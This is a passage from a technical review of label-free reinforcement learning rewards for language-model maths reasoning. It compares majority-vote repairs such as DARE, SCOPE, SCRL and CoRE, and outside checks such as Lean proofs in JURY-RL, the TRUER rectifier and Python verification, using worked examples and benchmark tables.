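$$\hat p(a)=\frac{n(a)/(u(a)+\epsilon)}{\sum_b n(b)/(u(b)+\epsilon)},\qquad r(a)=\hat p(a)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{n(a)}{M}\right)\big(1-u(a)\big)$$

Here n(a) is how many of the M rollouts give answer a, u(a) is the average token entropy of those rollouts, and ε is a small constant. An answer's share grows with its votes and shrinks with the model's uncertainty. The second term is a bonus for rare answers that the model wrote with little uncertainty. DARE also drops answers whose share falls below a threshold and rescales the rest.

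In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the correct answer 12 has two votes, 15 has four, and 9 and 20 have one each. Suppose the token entropies are 0.2 for 12, 0.3 for 15 and 0.4 for the others, and that α is 0.5. Without pruning, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Reward | Each 12 (correct) | Each 15 | 9 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| DARE without the bonus | +0.05 | +0.80 | −1.65 |
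| DARE with the bonus | +0.62 | +0.56 | −1.73 |
| DARE with the bonus, entropies of 12 and 15 swapped | −0.67 | +0.98 | −1.28 |

DARE can turn the penalty on the correct answer into a reward, but only if the model was more certain when it wrote the correct solutions.

Du and colleagues support the method with a theorem about lost information. Let R(Y) be the gold reward of a random rollout Y, and let R_MV be the reward it gets from a vote among the group P. The mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, satisfies

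$$I\big(R(Y);R_{\text{MV}}(Y;P)\big)\le I\big(R(Y);Y\big)$$

The theorem gives no reason to prefer DARE to the vote. A rollout's answer fully determines its gold reward, so the bound on the right-hand side is the entropy of the gold reward, which is 0.88 bits when 30 percent of rollouts are correct. No signal can carry more information about the gold reward than that, so the same bound applies to DARE's reward. Under the theorem, the vote also loses some information whenever both right and wrong answers are possible. This is false if the vote is always right, because the vote reward then equals the gold reward.

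A reward based on frequency alone would still make a tabular policy converge on its most common answer, as a vote between two rollouts does, so any correction has to come from the uncertainty terms.

The measured gains fit this. On AIME 2024 and AMC, the uncertainty-weighted shares alone beat the plain vote by only 0.7 to 0.9 points on two small models, while the full method, with the bonus and pruning, gained 2.3 to 4.0 points. Averaged over five benchmarks, DARE gained 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 on Qwen3-1.7B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The abstract's relative improvements of 25.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 5.3 percent on AMC come from two different models. The AIME improvement is a rise from 15.8 to 19.8 percent, or about one more problem out of 30.

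### Weighting votes by confidence within subgroups

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at the ACL conference in 2026) keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes how the winning answer is chosen. Its method, SCOPE, weights each vote by the model's confidence in the reasoning behind it. The confidence of a token is the average of −log p over the k most likely candidates for that position. This average is higher when the model is confident, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. With k = 5, five equally likely candidates at 20 percent each give 1.6, while one at 99 percent and four at 0.25 percent each give 4.8.

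SCOPE averages these values within each reasoning step and then across the steps, so a long, easy step can't dominate a solution's confidence. An answer's score is the summed confidence of the solutions that reach it. A correct answer reached by two solutions outscores a wrong one reached by three if its solutions' average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high.

Second, SCOPE splits the 64 rollouts into subgroups, each with its own pseudo-label. To choose each label, it draws 32 rollouts at random from the whole pool and takes a weighted vote. It sets the subgroup size by balancing how many rollouts match their labels against how many different labels appear.

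On a close question, voting within random subgroups spreads the reward between the leading answers. Suppose 20 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 16 give the correct one, the rest give scattered answers, and all are equally confident. The correct answer then wins in about a third of random subgroups of 32, and the correct rollouts in those subgroups earn a reward, whereas a plain vote would reward none of them. When one answer leads by a wide margin, every subgroup gets the same label and SCOPE behaves like the plain vote.

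Wang and colleagues tested SCOPE with four models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. It beat the plain vote in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gains were 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 for Qwen3-8B. Relative gains can mislead here too, since the 50 percent improvement for Llama on AIME 2025 is a rise from 0.96 to 1.44 percent, or about two more correct responses out of 480.

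Neither confidence weighting nor subgroups accounts for the gains by itself. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 47.1 percent with the plain vote, 47.9 with confidence weighting only, 47.7 with subgroups only and 52.7 with both. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.5 percent with the plain vote, 16.7 with confidence weighting only and 20.4 with subgroups only.

Better labels don't fully explain the improvement from SCOPE. In an audit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during training, label accuracy was 25.4 percent with the plain vote, 29.6 percent with confidence weighting over one large group, and 30.7 percent with the full method, which still left more than two thirds of the pseudo-labels wrong. Confidence weighting produced most of the improvement in the labels, but subgroups produced most of the improvement in AIME scores.

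### Abstaining when the vote is weak

Yan and colleagues proposed Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning (SCRL) because weak majorities get large advantages under GRPO. SCRL gives the most common answer a positive label only if it appears in at least 37.5 percent of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 64 rollouts, that means at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives its most common answer only about a sixth of the time, so SCRL would assign no positive label on many questions at first.

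SCRL can still learn from a question on which it abstains, because it also labels some answers as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if it has fewer than 12.5 percent of the votes and its solutions have at least the average token entropy for that question. The reward is

$$R_i=p(a_i)\,\mathbf 1[a_i=y^+]+\big(p(a_i)-0.125\big)\mathbf 1[a_i\in\mathcal N^-]-0.1\,\big(\bar H(a_i)-\bar H\big)$$

where p is the answer's share of the votes, y⁺ is the positive label if there is one, 𝒩⁻ is the set of negative labels, and the last term compares the answer's token entropy with the average for the question.

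GRPO can magnify that last term, even though it is small. Suppose the rollouts split evenly between two answers, so SCRL withholds the positive label. If the rollouts for one answer have an entropy of 0.25 and those for the other 0.29, their rewards are +0.002 and −0.002. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. The update then reinforces the answer the model wrote more confidently, as strongly as a plain vote would.

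Abstention also doesn't help when a wrong answer wins by a wide margin. In the example with eight rollouts, the wrong answer 15 has half of the votes and leads by 25 percentage points, so it passes both tests and becomes the positive label.

With 32 rollouts per question, SCRL's average gain over the plain vote on five benchmarks was 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 7.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 64 rollouts, the gains were 0.7 and 7.9 points. The large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come mostly from Minerva, a set of quantitative problems on which plain voting became unstable. With 32 rollouts, the plain vote peaked at 14.5 percent there before degrading, while SCRL reached 41.6 percent. Without Minerva, SCRL's average gain was between 1.8 and 2.8 points in all four comparisons.

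With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did worse than the vote on Minerva, by 2.1 and 4.0 points. Yan and colleagues blame the thresholds, which the vote rarely passes because the small model lacks the necessary physics knowledge and correct answers may split between different roundings or equivalent forms. The model therefore gets little positive feedback.

Negative labels seem to matter most when positive ones are scarce. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4 percent with the full method, 3.9 percent without the thresholds and 1.2 percent without negative labels, below its untrained score of 1.9 percent. The negative labels were almost always right, as expected, since nearly all of a weak model's rare answers are wrong.

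SCRL also preserved more of the model's occasional correct answers than the plain vote did. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and measured the share of AMC problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. That share fell from 67.5 percent before training to 54.2 percent with the plain vote and 60.2 percent with SCRL.

SCRL's gain depends on its settings, however. On AIME 2025 with 64 rollouts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.0 percent with the plain vote and 22.8 percent with SCRL. Changing the weight of the entropy term from 0.1 to either 0 or 0.2 lowered SCRL's score to 19.0 percent, and removing the required lead lowered it to 18.8 percent. A developer needs labelled problems to find settings that work.

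### Treating the rollouts as a graph

CoRE, the method of Mehrish and Vascon, compares the solutions as well as their answers. Each rollout is a point in a graph, and two points are connected only if their final answers match. The strength of the connection depends on two things:

- **Similar reasoning.** CoRE compares the four-character sequences in the two texts, giving more weight to distinctive ones. This part ranges from 0.55 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones.
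- **Confidence.** CoRE takes each rollout's average log-probability per token, c, and gives it the weight exp((c − c_max)/0.25), where c_max is the highest average in the group. It multiplies the connection by the square root of the product of the two weights.

The algorithm then gives each of the 64 rollouts a weight of 1/64 and repeatedly multiplies each weight by the support that rollout receives from the others, divided by the average support. Groups with strong internal support gain weight until one group has all of it. That group's answer becomes the pseudo-label. Rollouts with that answer earn a reward of up to 1, depending on how well they fit the group, and the others earn 0. A question gets a smaller update when the rollouts in its winning group support one another weakly.

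Because every rollout starts with the same weight, a larger group starts with more. If confidence is uniform and wording is ignored, the largest group always wins, so the majority vote is a special case. For a correct group of n* rollouts against a larger wrong group of m, Mehrish and Vascon derive the condition under which the correct one wins. Up to a small approximation, it is

$$\frac{c^*}{c_w}>\frac{m-1}{n^*-1}\,e^{-\delta/0.25}$$

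Here c* and c_w are the average similarities within the correct and wrong groups, and δ is the average log-probability per token in the correct group minus that in the wrong group.

Under this condition, similar wording alone rarely lets a minority win, because the similarity ratio can't exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Eight correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones would need a ratio of 23/7, or 3.3, and the two correct rollouts against four in the running example would need 3. Higher confidence in the correct rollouts quickly lowers the ratio they need. With equal similarity, the two correct rollouts win if δ is above 0.27, which means that their tokens are on average about 1.3 times as probable as those of the wrong rollouts.

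The condition does not depend on which group is correct, so a confident wrong minority can also overturn a correct majority. With equal similarity, two wrong rollouts override 40 correct ones if their log-probability is more than 0.92 per token higher. The method improves the labels only if confident minorities are right more often than the majorities they overturn.

### CoRE's 42 comparisons

Mehrish and Vascon have the broadest evidence of the four. They trained each of seven models on each of six question sets, with three random seeds per combination and the same settings throughout. CoRE gained 21.7 points on average over the untrained models, while the plain vote gained 20.4. Weighting votes by confidence without the graph gained 20.5, and using the graph without confidence gained 19.5.

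The average advantage of 1.3 points over the vote is uneven. This table averages it over the seven models for each question set.

| Question set | Average gain over the vote (points) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 4 only | +3.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500, level 5 only | +2.3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| AMC | +1.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPQA | +1.2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| MATH-500, all levels | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
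| AIME 2024 | −0.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The two hardest levels of MATH-500 supply about 70 percent of CoRE's total advantage over the vote, although CoRE lost to the vote on the full MATH-500 for six of the seven models. Outside those two levels, CoRE won 14 comparisons and lost 12. Mehrish and Vascon say that CoRE stays within seed variation of the vote when the majority is reliable, but for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 it lost by 1.7 points, while the seeds differed by a few tenths of a point.

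Some of the published figures also need checking. In three pairs of rows, two of them from levels 4 and 5, two different models have identical seed spreads for all four training methods, which suggests a copying error. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 48.6 percent on MATH-500 but 5.9 and 4.8 percent on those levels. The low scores may be due to a missing instruction to put the answer in a box, since according to the paper, models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family score near zero without it.

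Before any training, CoRE corrected ten of the roughly 34 wrong majority answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced on the 128 level 4 questions. It also changed four correct ones to wrong answers.

In most of the ten corrections, the "majority" was a group of empty or endlessly repeating responses. On one algebra question, five rollouts had no valid answer and only two had the correct answer, 83. Excluding unreadable answers from the vote would also remove some of these false majorities, without using a graph.

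One correction, in a geometry problem, did need the graph. Fourteen rollouts gave 35° and eight gave the correct 75°, with almost equal confidence. The plain vote, confidence weighting and the graph without confidence all chose 35°, while CoRE chose 75°. For that choice, the condition above requires the correct solutions to be about 1.5 times as similar to one another as the wrong ones.

### Rephrased questions and a slower voter

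The *Co-rewarding* paper changes where the votes come from. In the first version of its method, the model answers both a question and a rephrased form of it, and the majority answer to each form becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In the second version, the votes come from a teacher model whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters, so it follows the policy with a delay. If the teacher moved 1 percent of the way towards the policy at each step, about half of a sudden change in the policy would reach it after 69 steps. The third version combines the two.

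Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH with each version. The table gives the differences from the plain vote in percentage points.

| Source of the votes | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | +1.4 | +3.9 | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| Slow-moving teacher | +1.0 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −1.4 |
| Both | +1.6 | +1.2 | +5.0 | −2.5 |

The teacher is mainly meant to keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues report that their runs with a teacher didn't collapse, while runs with other label-free rewards often did. This fits the finding that frozen labels make training more stable. Unlike frozen labels, the teacher's labels can improve during training, but they change more slowly than fresh votes, which immediately reflect the model's mistakes.

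Rephrasing helps when the wording of a question causes the error. If the model misunderstands the concept, it will probably give the same wrong answer to the original and rephrased questions. A policy that answers 1 to everything would also earn the full reward, since its answers to the two forms would always agree. With a teacher, that policy would lose reward at first and then regain it as the teacher also came to answer 1.

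### How far the gains can be trusted

Three of the methods were tested on enough of the same models and benchmarks to compare them. The table gives each method's gain over the plain vote, as reported in its own paper.

| Model | Benchmark | DARE | SCOPE | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | +4.0 | +6.0 | −1.1 |
| | AMC | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| | MATH-500 | +0.6 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
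| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | | +5.6 | −3.9 |
| | AMC | | +5.5 | +2.0 |
| | MATH-500 | | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | | +4.8 | +2.2 |
| | AMC | | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| | MATH-500 | | −1.3 | −0.3 |

SCOPE looks best here, but the spread between seeds is large enough to change the ranking. When Mehrish and Vascon trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on plain votes for AIME 2024, the standard deviation across three seeds was 5.5 points, which is more than DARE's gain in the first row and nearly as much as SCOPE's. Du and colleagues report no spread between runs, and Wang and colleagues give a small range beside each score without explaining it.

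The researchers who proposed each method also ran or selected the baselines, and a method tends to do best in its own paper. *Co-rewarding* reports that training with rephrased questions mostly beats majority voting. Du and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also compared the two, and the rephrasing method had a lower average in all six comparisons, counting each model in each paper as one. Both groups trained on the test questions, which may not suit that method.

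SCOPE beat the plain vote by 5.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B in a comparison that Lin and colleagues ran to evaluate their competing method, the guard against the extinction window. Together, the results suggest that recounting the votes usually adds one to four points on small models, with larger gains on hard questions. CoRE's average gain of 1.3 points is the most reliable single estimate, because its evaluation covers the most models and repeats every run.

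### What the samples can correct

All of these methods depend on the model producing the correct answer at least occasionally, with some sign in the samples that it deserves more weight. If every rollout gives the same wrong answer, there is no other answer to favour. The methods also can't correct a wrong answer that wins with high confidence and similar reasoning across rollouts, because every signal they use supports it.

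When the correct answer is among the samples, the model's confidence is only a modest guide to which one it is. Yan and colleagues measured the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions before training. On AIME 2024, it was 0.208 for correct solutions and 0.288 for wrong ones, but the gap was smaller on MATH-500, at 0.245 and 0.272. In 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that weighting PaLM's votes by probability was no better than counting them equally. In CoRE's 42 comparisons, confidence weighting alone gained only 0.1 points over the plain vote.

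Training may weaken the signal further. Each update makes the tokens of a rewarded solution more probable, so if a wrong answer keeps winning the vote, the model also comes to write it confidently. A later vote weighted by confidence would then favour that answer both because more samples reach it and because each of those samples counts for more. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy gap in the first rollouts, before this could happen. Measuring it every few hundred steps, separately for questions with right and wrong majorities, would show how long the model's confidence remains useful for correcting its votes.

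## Repairs that bring in evidence from outside the model

A model's own samples can't expose a mistake that it makes confidently, so several teams have let outside evidence, such as a formal proof or a program's output, overrule the vote. An outside check helps only if its mistakes differ from the policy's. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

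### Proving the majority answer

JURY-RL, the method of Chen and colleagues, relies on Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program can check step by step. For each problem, the policy writes eight rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Three other models, each with 32 billion parameters, then try to prove it:

1. A formaliser translates the problem and the candidate answer into up to eight Lean statements.
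2. A consistency checker compares these statements with the original problem and selects one that it judges faithful.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof and stops at the first one that Lean accepts.

If a proof succeeds, rollouts with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A failure is inconclusive, because a correct answer can also fail if the translation goes wrong or the prover doesn't find a proof. Chen and colleagues then use a fallback reward called ResZero:

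$$r_i=\alpha\,\mathbf 1[i\in R]\,(z_i-\bar z)-c\,\alpha\,\mathbf 1[i\in M]+c\,\alpha^2$$

M is the set of rollouts that gave the majority answer, R is the set of the others, and α is the majority share. For a rollout in R, z_i is the fraction of the other rollouts in R that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of these fractions. The constant c is 0.01, and the last term makes the rewards sum to zero.

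In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the wrong answer 15 has four votes, the correct answer 12 has two, and 9 and 20 have one each. If the proof of 15 fails, the rewards and GRPO advantages are:

| | Each 15 | Each 12 (correct) | 9 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under a plain vote | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResZero reward | −0.003 | +0.086 | −0.081 |
| Advantage under ResZero | −0.04 | +1.46 | −1.37 |

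ResZero hardly penalises the majority here. It mainly reinforces the most common of the remaining answers and discourages the rarest ones.

Chen and colleagues multiply the reward by α so that the correction grows when the model is confidently wrong. But α multiplies every term, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The penalty on the majority matters more when the remaining answers are all the same or all different. Then z_i equals z̄ for every rollout in R, so only the small penalty separates the two sets, and GRPO scales it up to full strength. The rewards become the exact reverse of a plain vote's. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the eighth gets +2.65 instead of −2.65, even if the seven are right and Lean has failed to confirm it. This may be why the model's answers stayed varied at every positive c that Chen and colleagues tried but became much less varied when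 c was zero.

### How often the proofs succeed

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, 53.0 percent of majority answers passed the whole procedure at the start and 70.7 percent passed at step 400. Over the same period, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 50.9 to 67.9 percent. More answers passed than were correct, so some wrong ones must have passed.

Chen and colleagues found that, on the training problems, 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were correct and 88.0 percent of the correct answers passed. If the 84.5 percent figure held throughout the run, training rewarded a wrong answer on about 8 percent of problems at the start and 11 percent at the end. Plain voting would have rewarded a wrong answer on 49 percent at the start and 32 percent at the end.

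The errors come from the translation, since Lean accepts only valid proofs. If the formaliser drops the condition that a number must be positive, the prover may prove a different claim from the one in the problem. The policy doesn't write the formal statement, so its misreading goes undetected only if the other models make a compatible mistake. That is less likely, but the models aren't fully independent. The formaliser receives the candidate answer, which could bias its translation, and the Qwen team built both the consistency checker and two of the three policies.

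A proof can still be better evidence than a larger model's verdict. One problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The answer is 1152. A 72-billion-parameter judge set x equal to y without justification and reached the wrong verdict, while the prover found a proof that Lean accepted. On the training problems, 75.9 percent of the answers the judge accepted were correct.

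The fallback, ResZero, can reward a correct minority answer less often than the example above suggests. At the start of the run, the majority answer was wrong and a minority answer was correct on 7.6 percent of problems, while proofs failed on 47 percent, so in at least five out of six failures there was no correct alternative to reward. ResZero probably helps mostly by keeping the policy from settling on one answer too soon. The number of different answers per problem stayed high under JURY-RL and dropped quickly under plain voting.

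### JURY-RL against votes and gold rewards

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows averages of the scores they published for AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC. "At least once" is the share of problems that a model solves correctly in at least one of 4 to 16 attempts.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Plain vote | JURY-RL | Gold reward |
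|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Single response | 27.2 | 34.9 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| | At least once | 49.6 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Single response | 27.6 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| | At least once | 46.3 | 42.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single response | 29.7 | 43.1 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| | At least once | 56.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 62.5 |

JURY-RL beats the plain vote on every row and comes close to the gold reward on single responses. (The paper's summary table shows JURY-RL 1.5 points ahead of the gold reward on Qwen2.5-7B, but the individual scores put it 1.5 points behind.) The gains are larger where majorities are more often wrong. JURY-RL beats the vote by 4.4, 4.4 and 8.6 points on AMC competition problems, while the differences on grade-school GSM8K problems are 1.5, 0.3 and −0.2.

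One control experiment makes it hard to trust gaps of a few points. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails, which should make it identical to plain voting. Yet over all nine benchmarks, which also cover code and general knowledge, it scored 28.3 percent on Qwen3-1.7B-Base against 32.6 for plain voting, and 34.2 against 41.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the reinforcement of unverified majorities, but plain voting reinforces them too. Unless the two versions differ in some other way, the gap reflects how much two runs with the same reward can vary, and it is larger than JURY-RL's lead over plain voting, which is 2.8 points on the first model and 2.5 on the second.

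The other fallbacks were also worse than ResZero. Giving every rollout zero after a failed proof scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower, and rewarding a randomly chosen candidate scored 4 to 7 points lower. JURY-RL also beat the vote when the policy trained on the test questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 49.8 percent over five benchmarks, against 46.2 for the vote.

### A checker trained on labelled mistakes

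Shen and colleagues use a second language model as the outside check in TRUER, the method they proposed along with their audit of voted rewards. They train this model, the rectifier, on questions with known answers that the policy does not train on, and then freeze it.

The rectifier reads a question, a proposed solution and its final answer, then writes a short reason and a score from 0 to 9. Its training reward is 1 − 2(p − c)², where p is the score divided by 9 and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A reason that contradicts the score incurs a small penalty. Most training examples are correct majority solutions or wrong minority solutions, which a vote already handles well, so Shen and colleagues give more weight to wrong majority solutions and correct minority solutions. In the MATH-500 experiment, each of the 153 correct minority solutions counted about 32 times as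 much as each correct majority solution.

During training, the rectifier scores one solution that reaches the most common answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If it is lower, the rectifier checks the runner-up. If that fails too, every rollout gets zero, so the question gives no signal about which answer to prefer.

The table gives single-response accuracy for six experiments with a 4-billion-parameter rectifier, ordered by how often the plain vote's rewards were right. Because TRUER needs extra computation, Shen and colleagues also continued plain voting until it had used about as many GPU-hours as TRUER.

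| Model and questions | Vote's reward accuracy (%) | Plain vote (%) | Plain vote, equal GPU-hours (%) | TRUER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 95.5 | 69.6 | | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH level | 87.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | 87.7 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 74.8 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 61.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
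| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 24.8 |

TRUER's gain over the original voting runs tends to grow as the votes get worse, from 0.8 points in the first row to 10.8 for Llama. When voting is given equal computation, much of the gain disappears for Qwen3-1.7B, as longer training on plain votes nearly matches TRUER on AMC. Llama still gains 12.7 points in that comparison. Its rectifier was trained only on MATH questions, so what it learned carried over to a different competition. But gold rewards brought the same Llama model to 88.2 percent, so TRUER closed only about 28 percent of the gap between voting and gold rewards.

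Only the labels in this evidence are independent of any model's output, and the method needs a fair number of them. The AIME experiment used 30 labelled questions from 2025 to help train on 30 unlabelled ones from 2024, whereas recalibrating a selector for code took ten labels. The labels didn't always help much. On AMC, accuracy was 59.2 percent with an untrained Qwen3-4B rectifier and 59.4 percent with a trained one. On AIME, training the rectifier raised the policy's accuracy from 23.0 to 24.8 percent.

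Shen and colleagues also compared the rectifier with ignoring close votes, on one set of 92,160 responses. TRUER removed 73 percent of the false positives and kept 98 percent of the correct positive rewards. Requiring the winner to lead by ten votes out of 32 removed 75 percent and kept 94 percent, and it needs no labels or second model. The rectifier can also replace a wrong answer with the correct runner-up, but it accepted a runner-up only 73 times in 2,880 votes, and 25 of those were wrong. On one question it rejected the answer 2 and gave the answer 1 the top score of 9, although the correct answer, 501, appeared in none of the rollouts.

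### Running a program before counting the votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* keeps the vote but gives some rollouts more weight. A verifier model turns the reasoning in each of the 64 rollouts into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as ω votes instead of one:

$$\tilde y=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the output matches } a_i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

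In the example with eight rollouts, the two correct 12s would beat the four 15s if only the 12s passed the check and the weight ω were above 2. If all four 15s also passed, they would win at any value of ω.

Python's arithmetic is independent of the policy, but the program may not be, because it follows the rollout's reasoning. Running it should therefore catch a slip in multiplication more reliably than a mistake in setting up the problem. If a solution overlooks the word "positive" in the question, a program based on it will probably search negative numbers too and return the same wrong answer. A capable verifier could notice the error, since it also sees the question.

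Averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, this method beat plain voting by 1.5 to 2.9 points on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The paper's largest reported relative improvement, 31.6 percent on AIME, is a rise from 15.8 to 20.8 percent, or 1.5 more problems out of 30. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 points on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the three hardest. The benefit is therefore larger where wrong majorities are more common, but most of the gains on MATH-500 as a whole are smaller than the reported spread between runs.

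### Checkers that learn from the vote

Other methods train the verifier without labels. In CoVerRL (Pan and colleagues, 2026), the generator and the verifier improve together. According to Shen and colleagues, the majority answers supply contrasting examples that train the verifier, which then filters the pseudo-labels. A related method trains verification on questions with strong majorities and applies it to questions with weak ones.

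A verifier trained on majority votes can learn something general, such as what a careless calculation looks like, and use it to reject a wrong majority answer. But if a wrong answer wins the vote during training, the verifier learns to approve it. Because its evidence comes from the same source as the vote, it offers little protection against mistakes that the policy makes consistently.

Lin and colleagues compared CoVerRL with plain voting on four maths benchmarks. On average, CoVerRL beat voting by 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. The weakest model gained most. Lin and colleagues' own method, which uses no verifier, did better than CoVerRL on all three models, and SCOPE did better on two. Because CoVerRL competes with their method, they may not have run it with the best settings.

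### Answers from other models

A different model can also supply the answer. As a baseline for JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues used the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as labels. On the five maths benchmarks, the three policies trained this way averaged 39.1, 33.2 and 45.6 percent, about the same as with JURY-RL, and the training required no proofs. This method works only while a stronger model is available, and the policy will tend to learn that model's mistakes.

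A vote across several models needs no single stronger one, but its value depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose two models are each right on 60 percent of questions, and training rewards an answer only when both give it:

| How the errors overlap | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| They fail on unrelated questions and share half of their wrong answers there | 44% | 82% |
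| They fail on the same questions and share half of their wrong answers | 80% | 75% |
| They fail on the same questions and always share the wrong answer | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing. Models with similar training data may be close to that case even if they have different names. Before training, a developer could measure the overlap by counting how often the models' most common answers are wrong in the same way on a few hundred labelled questions.

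### Cost and coverage

The outside checks differ in how much work they add and how many questions they settle.

| Method | What it checks for each question | Added work | Questions without an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JURY-RL | The majority answer, with up to 16 proof attempts | About 200 seconds on a 100-second step at first | 47% at the start, 29% at step 400 |
| TRUER | One solution, sometimes two | About 42 seconds on a 177-second step, plus training the rectifier | 16% on MATH-500 |
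| Tool-verified voting | All 64 rollouts | One program for each rollout | None, because unverified rollouts still vote |

JURY-RL needs less computation as training goes on, because the system stores the result of each check and the policy increasingly repeats answers that the system has already checked. Its coverage is worse on hard problems. The formaliser produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4 percent of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7 percent of AIME 2025 problems, where wrong majorities are more common.

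JURY-RL, TRUER and tool-verified voting can also choose only among answers the policy produces. In the JURY-RL run, 78 to 85 percent of groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout, and checking the second and third most common answers too didn't improve accuracy. When no rollout is correct, an outside check can stop the policy from learning a mistake, but the right answer has to come from more samples, a stronger model or a person.
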